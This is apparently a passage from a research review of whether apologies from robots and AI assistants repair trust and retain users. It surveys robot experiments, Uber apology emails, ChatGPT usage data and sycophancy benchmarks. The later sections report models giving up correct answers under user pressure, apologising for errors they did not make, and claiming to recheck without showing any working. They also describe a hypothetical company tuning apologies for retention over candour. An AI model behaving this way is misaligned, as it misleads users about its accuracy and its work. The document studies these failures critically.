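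In the 2022 experiment, the robot responded to each error with the same message. The apology was "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time" and the promise was "I'll do better next time and get the right box". In the denial, the robot insisted that the box was correct and that something else must have gone wrong. The explanation, "I see, that was the wrong serial number", acknowledged the error but gave no cause.

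Their best-known experiment, *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), compared these four strategies using the warehouse. A University of Michigan School of Information press statement, *Robot* (2023), reports that 240 people took part and that no strategy fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, adds that neither perceived ability nor perceived integrity was fully repaired. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked least well. Denial could work in the accountant experiments because nobody knew the truth, but here the participants could see the serial number.

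Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the experiment did not measure how ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity changed after each failure. An apology might have worked well after box 3 but no longer worked by box 9, or it might never have had much effect. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, a promise after a wrong box repaired perceived benevolence but not ability or integrity. This seems reasonable, since a promise may show good intentions but doesn't make a robot better at reading serial numbers.

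Robert presents the result as a possible limit on restoring trust, and worries that workers will bypass a robot they no longer trust. But a robot that gets three boxes in ten wrong is less able than one that gets them all right, so people would have been mistaken to fully restore their rating of its ability. Esterwood advises that robots should be sure they have mastered a new task before they try to repair trust.

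The 2022 experiment does show how trust changed after each error, because its 100 participants rated their trust just before and just after every wrong box. We can compare their reactions with those of the imaginary observer who estimates accuracy by counting right and wrong results, starting with one of each. The table's bottom row shows how much further trust fell with a robot that erred and stayed silent than with one that made no errors.

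| | Box 3 | Box 6 | Box 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's estimate before the error | 75% | 71% | 70% |
| Observer's estimate after the error | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| Extra fall in participants' trust | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The observer reacts less than half as strongly to the third error as to the first, because by then an error is no surprise. Participants seem to have reacted about as strongly to each error, which suggests they weren't getting used to failure. But with only 20 people per group, the margin of error is more than half a point either way, so the experiment could have missed a real decline.

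None of the four messages made a clear difference to average trust after any of the three errors. After the second error, people who liked the idea of working with robots lost less trust if the robot made a promise, while people who disliked the idea may have responded worse to a promise than to anything else. This pattern was gone by the third error and may be a chance result, given the small groups. If it is real, their existing attitude toward robots made some people readier to believe a promise the robot had already failed to keep.

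A larger experiment suggests that the effect of an apology also depends on how much people believe a robot can feel. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) analysed 400 people, after replacing 296 others who failed attention checks. Before the task, participants rated the robot's capacity for conscious experience, such as emotion or pain. For each extra point on that scale, trust held up 0.44 points better when the robot apologised after an error, but only 0.15 points better when it stayed silent. Promises showed no such pattern. Among people who gave the robot high ratings, apologies kept working even after repeated failures.

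The robot was right 70% of the time regardless of what people believed about its feelings, so people who believed it had feelings had no better reason than others to keep trusting it. Esterwood and Robert say that designers could make apologies more effective by making robots seem friendlier, but warn that this may be deceptive and that repairing trust can lead people to trust a robot that can't do the job. The warning probably applies even more to chatbots, which can express feelings far more fluently than a warehouse robot with one scripted line.

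Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested a real four-legged robot with 30 participants. In one task the robot delivered bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage, which is closer to what a chatbot does. After a failure in each task, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Because the tasks differed, we can't tell from the gap whether a second apology works less well than a first. Most of the recovery was on questionnaire items about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partially.

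### The same failure or a new one each time

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) compared a robot that drops something three times with one that fails in three different ways. Repeated drops may just be due to a bad gripper, but three different failures could mean almost anything is wrong with the robot. Each of the 54 participants solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. They took turns fitting seven flat shapes into an outline, with the robot placing four and the participant three.

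The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding the piece. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw one of each. Every participant saw the robot show all three levels of awareness, one after each failure.

| Awareness | What the robot said | Who put a misplaced or dropped piece right |
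|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The participant, if they noticed |
| Partial | That something might have gone wrong, with an apology | The participant, at the robot's request |
| Full | What had gone wrong, with an apology | The robot |

After the faultless first puzzle, participants rated their trust at 6.66 out of 7 and the robot's intelligence at 4.67 out of 5. After the first failure, these ratings fell to 5.69 and 4.19. The next two failures lowered them little further. After the second failure, both ratings rose among people who saw the same failure again and fell slightly among people who saw a new one. For trust, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), although the paper's abstract says that repeated failures of one kind reduced trust less. For intelligence, the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance,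 and it had disappeared by the third failure.

The same-failure group had only six people for each kind of failure, so the experiment could have missed a real effect on trust. There ought to be some effect, because the two patterns call for different behaviour. Suppose a student gets 20 references, 20 calculations and 20 translations from an assistant, checks them all and finds three errors. If all three are in the references, the counting observer estimates an error rate of 18% for references and 5% for the other tasks. If there is one error of each kind, the estimate is 9% for every task. If checking takes five minutes and a missed error wastes an hour, as assumed earlier, checking saves time when the error rate is above about 8%. The student should therefore check only the references in the first case and everything in the second.

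The robot's reaction affected trust more than the sequence did. After the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, showing partial or full awareness clearly increased trust compared with showing none. After it froze, awareness made no clear difference. Some participants took the pause for normal processing time, and there was nothing to correct afterwards.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the apology from the effects of noticing and fixing errors. Both aware versions of the robot apologised, and the fully aware one also diagnosed and corrected its misplaced or dropped pieces. No version noticed an error without apologising, or fixed one without speaking. Participants' comments suggest that practical help mattered a lot. One said of the silent robot, "I was very lost and unsure whether to help or not", but was impressed by how quickly the fully aware robot fixed its mistake. The fully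 aware robot also deserved a better rating because it left the puzzle in the right state without anyone's help.

More surprisingly, the partially aware robot did almost as well, though it couldn't say what had gone wrong and left the participant to fix it. A vague admission may be enough to keep most of the trust. It is also quite useful in a tangram puzzle, because the participant can see which piece is out of place. "Something in this bibliography may be wrong" is much less useful to a student, who would have to check every entry. Corrections are also easier to check in the puzzle, since anyone can see that a triangle now fits, while a replacement reference has to be looked up.

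Trust also depended on the previous failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that it fell more sharply when a failure followed a freeze than when it followed a serious error, perhaps because a freeze leaves people expecting little trouble. They recommend that robots give fuller explanations or run extra safety checks when a serious failure follows a mild one, though only the checks would make the next failure less likely.

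### Promises, kept and broken

A promise tells people what to expect, so another failure also breaks the promise. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues tested how this affects trust in an online experiment with a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its non-verbal signals. The robot apologised, and in some cases added a warning or a promise. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, trust fell further when the robot made a promise and then failed again than when it did not respond to its failure at all.

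Promises helped in other experiments. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one by Karli, Cao and Huang (2023) in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation of the failure did. In another, by Wang and colleagues, a promise repaired trust only when the robot also gave an explanation. This may be because an explanation can give people a reason to think the robot can keep its promise.

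These results are compatible if a promise raises trust when the robot makes it and lowers trust when the robot breaks it. An experiment that ends before the next failure would then measure only the increase. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also used different tasks and compared promises with different things. A direct test would give all participants the same promise, then randomly assign them to a robot that keeps it or one that breaks it. It would also have to measure the final level of trust, because a larger drop may only mean that trust started higher, as in the worked example of the checkable diagnosis.

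The warehouse robot result doesn't fit well with the idea that broken promises are especially damaging to trust. The robot promised to do better after box 3 and again after box 6, and failed again after each promise, yet it didn't clearly lose more trust than a silent robot. Perhaps the groups were too small to show a difference. The wording may also have helped, because the robot promised to get the right box "next time", and each time it got the next two boxes right before failing again. A chatbot that says "from now on I will check every reference" breaks its promise as soon as it leaves one unchecked. A company that wanted to protect trust could choose looser wording, such as "next time", without improving the chatbot.

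By contrast, *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied trust after a single refusal. Its 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot that refused a request for help halfway through. The robot said either "I'm busy" or that it had to help someone leave the building first. In both versions, it did have to help someone leave. It came to help the participant thirty seconds later and cooperated for the rest of the game.

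| Trust out of 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, and its advantage appeared only as the robot continued to help. Even participants who were told "I'm busy" regained about half of the trust they had lost, based only on the robot's later behavior. The advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table, because on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by almost the same amount in both groups (6.4 and 5.8 points). A justified refusal also differs from an error. Still, the robot gave people a reason to trust it again by behaving well, unlike an assistant that keeps inventing references.

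### Trust that grows while the error rate stays the same

Trust can also rise while a system keeps failing at the same rate. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite three examples, all from 2025. Alzahrani and colleagues had people interact with NAO, a small humanoid robot, over several sessions. Its error rate was constant, but participants reported more trust over time, and their smiles and steadier voices also suggested growing trust. Benford and colleagues watched professional dancers come to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned what it would suggest and how to adjust its plans.

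Trust can rise and still be well calibrated even if the system has not improved, because a system becomes more useful once you know where it fails. Suppose an assistant gives a student 100 references, of which 30 are false, and all the false ones are among the 40 that date from before 1990. At five minutes each, checking every reference takes 500 minutes. If the student has noticed the pattern, she can check only the 40 old ones and catch every error in 200 minutes. She is then right to trust the assistant more than before, at least on recent work.

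After weeks of false references and polite apologies, another student might have stopped minding the errors. This student checks ten references at random, misses about 27 of the 30 false ones, and loses about 1,670 minutes in all. Both students could truthfully tell a researcher that their trust had grown.

The logistics professionals look more like the first student, because they changed the system's plans where it tended to go wrong. The dancers do too, if they used what they had learned to keep out of the robot's way. The smiles at NAO could mean that people had learned how it behaved or just that they felt at ease with it. To find out, a researcher could count how many of the system's errors people catch in the first and last sessions. If trust has risen and people catch at least as many errors as before, they have probably learned where the system fails, but if they catch fewer, they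 have become used to failure.

An apology such as "I often get older references wrong" would help a student find the pattern sooner, if it's true, but a stock apology after every false reference may just make the failures easier to tolerate.

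## Field and usage evidence: whether apologies keep people using a failing system

People in the robot experiments had to stay until the task was over, however badly the robot did. Outside the laboratory, people can stop using a failing system, and a company can count who comes back. Three studies measured continued use after a failure: how long people played a game, how much they spent on rides, and how many messages they sent to ChatGPT the following week.

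### A sympathetic computer and a dull game

In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, Klein, Moon and Picard (1999) told 70 people that they were testing a new web-based game and might win $100. For half of them, the software faked internet delays, freezing the character on screen while the clock kept running. After five minutes, the computer gave each player one of three questionnaires. The first gave players no way to report a problem. The second let them describe the problem and how they felt about it. The third had mostly the same questions as the second, but the computer responded to the answers with sympathy.

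The sympathetic software might begin "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game", then ask whether that was about right and say that it "must feel lousy". It also apologised: "This computer apologizes to you for its part in giving you a crummy experience."

Everyone then played again for at least three minutes and could continue for up to twenty. Players who had received sympathy played longest, and those who had been allowed to vent played no longer than those who had been ignored. Playing times differed between the three groups by much more than chance would usually produce (F(2,64) = 8.00). This result implies that the choice of questionnaire accounted for about a fifth of the variation in playing time, excluding the effect of the delays.

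However, the second game had no delays. In a longer paper on the experiment, Klein and colleagues note that users carried on with the system that had frustrated them. By then it had stopped failing, so the experiment can't show whether sympathy would have kept people playing a game that continued to freeze.

It's also unclear whether the sympathy made up for the delays. Players who had experienced no delays also played longer after the sympathetic questionnaire, and it did not clearly work better on the frustrated players. The software matched its reply to the frustration each player reported, so some players probably got a milder version. Perhaps people stay longer with software that is attentive to them. The apology was only one part of the package, so its separate effect is unknown.

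According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Handling frustration, Relational and Caring computers, Empathy*, the players were mostly MIT students, and they confirmed that the game was as boring as the researchers intended. The extra playing time may be a sign that frustration had eased, as Klein and colleagues interpret it, but it also means that the sympathetic software got people to spend longer on a boring game in a second round that offered no prize.

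In *Computer Response to User Frustration*, the master's thesis behind the experiment, Klein (1999) argues that fixing the fault is almost always insufficient, because the user still feels frustrated and dislikes the system. He therefore asks what a computer can do about the emotion instead of the problem. His example is a user who can't get a file to print before a deadline. The approach makes sense there, since the computer may be unable to help with the printer, but less so for a chatbot that invents references, because a student may check the library catalogue out of irritation.

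### Emails to Uber riders

The largest study tested messages from a company, not replies from a conversational system. Halperin and colleagues, three of whom worked at Uber at the time, ran it in six of the company's largest markets in 2017. It covered 1.5 million riders whose trips ended later than the app first estimated, generally by at least 10 to 15 minutes. Uber emailed most of them an hour after the trip, and the researchers tracked the riders' spending for 84 days.

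Riders got one of three apologies with or without a $5 coupon, a coupon alone, or nothing. The basic apology said the trip had taken longer than estimated and "we know that's not ok". Another said the estimate was off and "that's our fault". The third said "we're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on". None used the word "sorry", though each expressed regret or accepted some blame.

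An apology by itself didn't bring more people back. Within a week, 67.2% of riders who got only an apology took another trip, compared with 67.4% of those who got nothing and 68.0% of those who got only a coupon. The next table gives the estimated change in spending compared with riders who got nothing, after subtracting the value of any coupons used.

| Email | First 7 days | First 56 days | First 84 days |
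|---|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.8% | −0.9% |
| Apology accepting fault | +0.6% | −0.6% | −0.6% |
| Apology with promise | −0.2% | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +1.1% | +0.9% |
| Apology accepting fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% | +1.1% |
| Apology with promise and coupon | +0.8% | −0.5% | −0.6% |

The standard errors are about half a percentage point, or a little more for the promises, so many of these figures could be due to chance. But the coupon clearly helped in the first week, and adding an apology to it made no obvious difference. Halperin and colleagues separately estimated that riders spend 5 to 10% less after a very late trip than similar riders whose trip was on time. If so, even the best emails recovered less than a third of the loss.

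These effects are small partly because riders opened only about 30% of the emails. Users will almost certainly see a chatbot's apology, since it appears in the middle of a conversation. But the ridesharing company Via ran a similar experiment and also found that an apology without a coupon had no clear effect, while a $5 coupon after a bad ride raised spending.

Halperin and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result. Abeler and colleagues found that, on an auction website, an apology that cost little worked better than money. The experiment measured whether customers changed their rating of the seller, which cost them almost nothing. Customers may also have taken the money as a bribe. After an apology, people seem more willing to improve a rating than to spend more money.

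### Promises and repeated apologies

The apologies without a coupon did worse over time and, taken together, had reduced spending by day 84. The apology that promised to do better did worst, with spending 1.6% lower over 56 days than with no email, although that estimate is only about twice its standard error. Halperin and colleagues, who published the study in 2022, warned that such an apology can be worse than sending nothing.

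Some riders in the promise group had a second late trip, and Uber sent a random half of them another apology. It did the same after a third late trip for those who had already received two apologies. The second apology made no clear difference, with or without a coupon. The third had no clear effect without a coupon, but with one it reduced spending over the following week. The number of rides fell too, so the drop in spending didn't come only from riders using the coupon on trips they would have taken anyway.

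The comparison group had three late trips and received two apologies with coupons. The experiment therefore shows that sending the third apology was worse than withholding it, but not that three apologies were worse than none.

Halperin and colleagues attribute this to the broken promise, in line with their theory. Only the apologies with coupons backfired, although the others made the same promise. This may be because riders never believed the apologies without coupons, as the signalling theory predicts, and so had no raised expectations to disappoint. Alternatively, the third email may have drawn attention to a delay that some riders would not otherwise have minded.

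An unprompted apology from a chatbot may be the only way a student learns that a reference is false. The admission would be worth making even if it led the student to use the chatbot less.

### ChatGPT's apologies and the next week's use

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university, who were each paid $10. The histories contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. Two researchers sorted a sample into 42 kinds of message, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. One kind was an apology from ChatGPT, and another, "stated limitations", covered replies in which it said it couldn't or wouldn't do something.

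They then used each student's counts for one week to predict how much that student would use ChatGPT the next week. Apologies were the strongest positive predictor, with a coefficient of 30.75. With the model's other variables held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in apologies in one week predicts about 31 more interactions the following week.

| What happened more often this week | Predicted change in interactions next week |
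|---|---|
| ChatGPT apologised | +30.75 |
| Student asked for help applying a theory or formula | +17.52 |
| Student asked for help improving writing | +9.15 |
| ChatGPT gave a wrong or inconsistent answer | −9.37 |
| Student asked for clarification | −10.00 |
| Student expressed frustration | −11.93 |
| ChatGPT stated a limitation | −12.03 |
| Student rephrased or corrected a request | −12.62 |

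Ammari and colleagues propose "repair gratification" to explain the first row, meaning the satisfaction of having a conversation put right after it has broken down. They start from the theory that people use a medium for what it gives them, such as useful work, enjoyment or company. On their account, users get this satisfaction in addition to the corrected answer and the pleasure of seeing the system take responsibility.

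In one example, ChatGPT says that three of four statements about automata theory are true, then says only two are true. The student objects, ChatGPT replies "You are correct. I apologize for the error", and the student writes "okay thank you" and moves on. In another, ChatGPT gives a mean as 11, the student asks whether it should be 12.167, and ChatGPT apologises and agrees.

In both cases the student had already found the right answer, so ChatGPT contributed little beyond agreement. The students may have found that satisfying, but the researchers didn't interview anyone and inferred the gratification from what the students typed. The researchers also argue that an apology works because students don't expect a machine to admit fault. But they say students soon learned to expect ChatGPT's refusals, and students would presumably have got used to its apologies too.

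### What the coefficient of 30.75 can support

Apologies rarely come alone. A student who gets one has usually just seen a wrong answer, and has often complained or rephrased the request. If apologies, wrong answers, expressions of frustration and rephrased requests all rise by one standard deviation, the predicted change is

30.75 − 9.37 − 11.93 − 12.62 = −3.17.

So the model predicts slightly less use after a week with more failures of this kind and the apologies that come with them. The large positive figure applies only when apologies increase but errors and complaints do not, which would be unusual. When predictors rise and fall together, their effects are hard to separate, and a regression can easily produce a large positive coefficient for one and large negative coefficients for the others.

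The categories are also hard to separate. Each message got only one label, and the researchers' examples overlap. "You are correct, I apologize for the mistake earlier" is an example of an apology, but the same words open an example of a wrong or inconsistent answer. A reply apologising for having no web access counts as an apology, while one apologising for being unable to assess an essay counts as a stated limitation. The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels against human ones and found good agreement, but they report it only for five broad categories, and all three of these labels fall within the same one.

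Heavy use may also explain some of the link between apologies and later use. Someone who sends ChatGPT 200 messages in a week will see more errors and apologies than someone who sends ten, and will probably send more messages the next week too. The statistical model includes the counts of other kinds of message, which removes some of this difference. But Ammari and colleagues say that they did not separate the effect of more apologies from that of more messages overall, and that a heavy assignment period could raise both one week's apologies and the next week's use. For example, a student whose program still doesn't work would return the next week to finish the assignment, whether or not ChatGPT had apologized.

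Their other model predicts how long each student's history lasts. For each kind of message, it gives a hazard ratio, which compares the risk of stopping at any given time. A ratio of 0.5 would mean half the risk. The ratio was 0.03 for stated limitations and 0.01 for wrong or inconsistent answers. Taken literally, the second ratio would mean that such answers cut the risk of stopping by 99%. Apologies had no clear effect.

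More likely, the model has too little data. It has 23 predictors and only 36 students, so extreme ratios can easily appear by chance. Every history also ends when the student donated it, so a short one may belong to someone who had only just started using ChatGPT. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that a student who kept using ChatGPT after donating would count as having stopped.

Ammari and colleagues distinguish apologies that come with a correction from those that don't, and from those that ChatGPT repeats automatically. In one 91-turn conversation about an assembly-language program, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns without producing a working fix, and the student never returned to the topic. They conclude that people stay because of the correction and leave if it doesn't come.

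That is plausible, but the regression can't confirm it because it combines all three kinds of apology. The 91-turn conversation shows that the student gave up on this problem, but not that they left ChatGPT. It also shows that usage is a poor measure of benefit, since the student would rank among the most engaged users by message count but got nothing that worked.

The negative result for stated limitations is even less informative about honesty. Most of these replies were refusals or statements that ChatGPT couldn't browse the web, see an image or run code. One student replied "dumbass" and left after ChatGPT said it couldn't see their colouring-book pages. People lose interest in a tool that can't do what they ask. The study had no category for an assistant that answers and adds "I often get older references wrong". Many of the limits also no longer apply to leading assistants, which can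 now search the web, read images and run code.

### Whether a repaired failure beats no failure

Ammari and colleagues say that an apology "is worth more than a correct first answer". Marketing researchers have long studied a similar idea, the service recovery paradox, in which customers end up more satisfied after a failure and an excellent recovery than if nothing had gone wrong. Saying that an apology is better than a correct answer is a much stronger claim than saying it is better than silence, because an apology could restore half the trust lost through a mistake and still leave the company worse off than if it had made no mistake.

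de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, combined the results of 21 studies. They found the paradox for satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.125 between having had a well-handled failure and being satisfied. In more familiar terms, if you picked one customer who had experienced such a failure and another who had experienced none, the first would be the more satisfied about 57% of the time.

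For intentions to buy again, the correlation was −0.072, in the opposite direction but not clearly different from zero. At that correlation, a customer who had experienced a failure would be more inclined to buy again than one who hadn't about 46% of the time. De Matos and colleagues suggest that customers can appreciate how a company handled a problem and still remember that it got the job wrong. They also call for tests of what customers actually do, since these results cover only intentions.

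The effect on satisfaction was strongest in hotels and averaged slightly below zero in studies of services other than hotels and restaurants. De Matos and colleagues think this may be partly because hotel guests can't easily go elsewhere mid-trip. An employee whose company pays for only one chatbot is in a similar position, whereas a private user can switch in seconds.

These studies also looked at strong recoveries, which can include compensation or a free service. A chatbot's "I apologize for the confusion" is a much weaker recovery. de Matos and colleagues expected the paradox to be more likely after a first failure than after a repeated one, when customers start to blame the company, but they had too few studies to test this. The debate continues, and Lim, Saha and Das (2025) report evidence for the paradox in *From service failure to brand loyalty*. Going by the pooled results, though,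 a student could enjoy having ChatGPT admit a mistake and be no more likely to use it again than if it had been right.

### What a company would gain

If apologies keep people using an assistant and openness about its limits drives them away, a company that tuned its assistant to maximise continued use would end up with one that apologises readily and says little about where it fails.

A company could choose apologies that keep people using a failing system without intending to. In a hypothetical test, it compares two replies to a student who has found a false reference. In the first, the assistant apologises warmly and offers another reference. In the second, it says that it often invents references and suggests checking them in a library catalogue. Students who get the first reply send an average of 40 messages the following week, while those who get the second send 36 because they do some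 of their searching in the catalogue. A team that judged the replies by messages sent would choose the first, even if the second group handed in far fewer false references.

Such a test would also favour an assistant that apologises when users complain about an error and otherwise doesn't mention it. Users who complain already know about the error, so an apology can only help to keep them, while users who haven't noticed it may leave if they are told.

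The argument's assumptions are weaker than its reasoning. None of the three studies shows that an apology alone keeps people using a system that continues to fail, and most of the evidence that candour drives them away comes from refusals.

Maximising use over a longer period might also give a different answer. In the first week, Uber riders who got the basic apology spent an average of $45.86, compared with $45.42 for those who got nothing. A manager who stopped the experiment there might have decided to apologise to everyone, but the advantage had gone by day 84. Users may also leave when they eventually discover how often an assistant is wrong, which gives its owner some reason to be honest. The owner has less reason to be honest about errors that users never discover.

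More use doesn't always mean more profit. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and spends 91 turns on a program that never works uses computing time without bringing in extra revenue. A company that funds its assistant through advertising would have a stronger reason to keep that conversation going.

This evidence doesn't show that any AI company trains or selects its assistant's apologies to keep people using it. Uber's marketing department wrote apologies that the company compared by how much riders spent afterwards, so companies can run such tests. But those apologies were emails about late cars, and the researchers published the experiment with a warning against careless apologies. Ammari and colleagues studied conversations between students and ChatGPT, not OpenAI's decisions. ChatGPT could have learned to apologise habitually during training without anyone looking at retention.

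Ammari and colleagues say that continued use is valuable only as far as it supports students' learning and well-being. They want universities to treat how often an assistant apologises as a teaching decision, and not leave it entirely to the company. To find out whether a company was using apologies to keep users, a university would need to see the company's internal tests, including whether the company kept a wording that increased use while users' work got worse.

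## Tests and incidents: whether assistants' apologies match what went wrong

Outsiders can test what a company's assistant apologises for, though they can't see the company's private tests of which wording keeps users. Researchers have given many models scripted complaints and checked whether the apology came with a changed answer, and whether the new answer was better. Others have checked whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour are true.

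### Whether an apology means that the answer has changed

The most direct evidence comes from the 32,340 replies that Alnasser and colleagues collected. They prepared 30 questions in each of seven subjects, including health, law and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After the model answered, a scripted user disputed the claim or its sources, questioned the model's competence or its right to give advice, or said the advice could do harm. Each objection had mild, medium and strong versions, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false." This made 2,310 scenarios for each of the 14 models, which ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to small models that ran on the researchers' own computers.

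Another language model then labelled 65.0% of the replies as keeping the original claim, 18.4% as softening it, 15.1% as dropping it and only 1.5% as replacing it with a different one. Replies with an apology kept the claim only slightly less often than the rest (59% against 68%). The table shows this comparison per 1,000 replies.

| | Kept the claim | Changed the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
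| Apology | 192 | 135 | 327 |
| No apology | 458 | 215 | 673 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

An apology appears in 135 of the 350 replies that changed the claim (39%) and in 192 of the 650 that kept it (30%). This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, where a ratio of 1 would mean that an apology gave no information about whether the claim had changed.

When a user complains about an answer, the chance that the model's reply changes the claim is 35%. That chance is 41% if the reply opens with "I apologise" and 32% if it contains no apology, so the user has to read the rest in either case to find out whether the claim changed.

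You would learn much more from knowing which model you are talking to. Grok 4.1 and the Qwen models kept their claims about nine times in ten, 25 to 28 percentage points more often than average. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of the small models kept theirs well under half the time, 24 to 31 points less often than average. More than 85% of Grok's apologies came with an unchanged claim, while Haiku's more often came with a concession, but this roughly matches how often each model concedes in general.

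Models also apologised more often when the user sounded more annoyed. They apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild objections, 33.1% to medium ones and 42.4% to strong ones. Each first answer was tested with all three wordings, so answer quality was the same at each level. Alnasser and colleagues report no matching rise in revised claims.

Two automated judges rated about 96% of the answers to factual questions correct, so most needed no apology. Even if every wrong answer drew an apology, about seven in eight apologies would have followed a correct answer, assuming models apologised as often on factual questions as they did overall. In one reply, a model that had correctly dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989 told the user "You are right!", gave the same date again and apologised for an error it had not made.

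The ratio of 1.3 is approximate. More than half of the "changed" claims were only softened, as when a model conceded that the Berlin Wall was opened and did not exactly fall, and the ratio might be higher for claims that models dropped altogether. The automated judge agreed with a human on whether a reply contained an apology 97% of the time, but on what had happened to the claim only 71% of the time. Two humans agreed with each other no more often. Random labeling errors make real differences look smaller, so the true ratio may be somewhat higher. But even a ratio of 2 would raise the chance of a changed claim only from 35% to 52%.

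The scripted users also gave no evidence and stopped after one objection. A student who says they searched the library catalogue for an article and found nothing gives the model much better grounds for changing its answer. Models may apologise more selectively when the complaint includes evidence.

A reader who reads the rest of the reply may still misunderstand it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models respond when a user's request contains a false statement, such as when a student asks for study materials about something untrue. The models objected in 65% of replies, but 29% of all replies mixed an objection with praise or agreement, often with the agreement first. In a study with 300 people, readers sometimes took replies that objected as neutral or even as agreeing. These results aren't about apologies, but "you're right, I apologise" followed by the same answer similarly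 mixes agreement with disagreement.

### Giving up a correct answer

A model can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer. The best-known early test is the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, in which Laban and colleagues challenged the answers of ten models. According to Alnasser and colleagues, the models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

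Later models seem less likely to change an answer when the user only asks "Are you sure?" In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), that question changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model. When the user asserted something false, models changed 15% to 34% of their answers and reversed 13% to 27.5% of judgements that had been correct. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the fall from 46% is only a rough measure of progress.

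*Not One Belief* (2026), which studied short factual answers, found that challenges that offered no argument or evidence led models to abandon correct answers, and that neither challenging a model nor asking again corrected wrong ones. Asking "Are you sure?" about a name or a date therefore seems to risk losing a correct answer without helping to fix a wrong one.

Current models differ greatly. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen of them on a standard engineering exercise, working out the forces in the bars of a truss. The models first solved 200 problems themselves. They then received a correct worked solution to each, with a message from a student who was certain it was wrong. The student said that friends, a professor and the answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was.

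| Model | Problems it solved | Correct work it confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

On problems that the models had solved themselves, their rate of rejecting the student's correct work ranged from 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash). In nearly all of these failures, the model declared the work wrong. The form it had to complete had a field for the number of the first faulty step, and models that filled it in were identifying a mistake that did not exist.

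Disagreement from a professor and an answer key is evidence, and a human tutor who heard of it would look again. But the models had the whole solution and were good at checking. When the student's work contained an error and the student just asked whether it was correct, every model found the faulty step at least 90% of the time. Apostolakis and colleagues never asked that neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault rather than from the student's insistence.

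Counting how often a model changes its answer also combines cases where it rechecks its work and finds a mistake, as the user wanted, with cases where it just gives in. Both may begin with the same apology. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the two kinds of change using questions with a definite answer, such as whether a counter in a small program ends up above a certain number. They replayed the same conversation for each model with and without the user's objection, so that they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

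Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly rechecked its answers when users objected. It showed numerical working in 15% of replies when there was no objection, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in to objections. When a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, it changed its answer in 98% of the replies in which it showed no working, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one conversation, it had correctly traced a program through 54 rounds, but after the objection it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value.

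Users can learn little from "Let me recheck that", but a lot from working they can follow. However, a detailed derivation can also make a mistake harder to correct. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a derivation with one corrupted step and presented it as the model's own earlier work. When challenged, the model defended the wrong answer more firmly than it defended a wrong answer that came with no derivation.

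They also found that models that resist one kind of pressure may give way to another. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when a user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when a user expressed doubt. A company could therefore correctly report that its assistant withstands "Are you sure?" even though users could still talk it out of correct answers by disagreeing with it.

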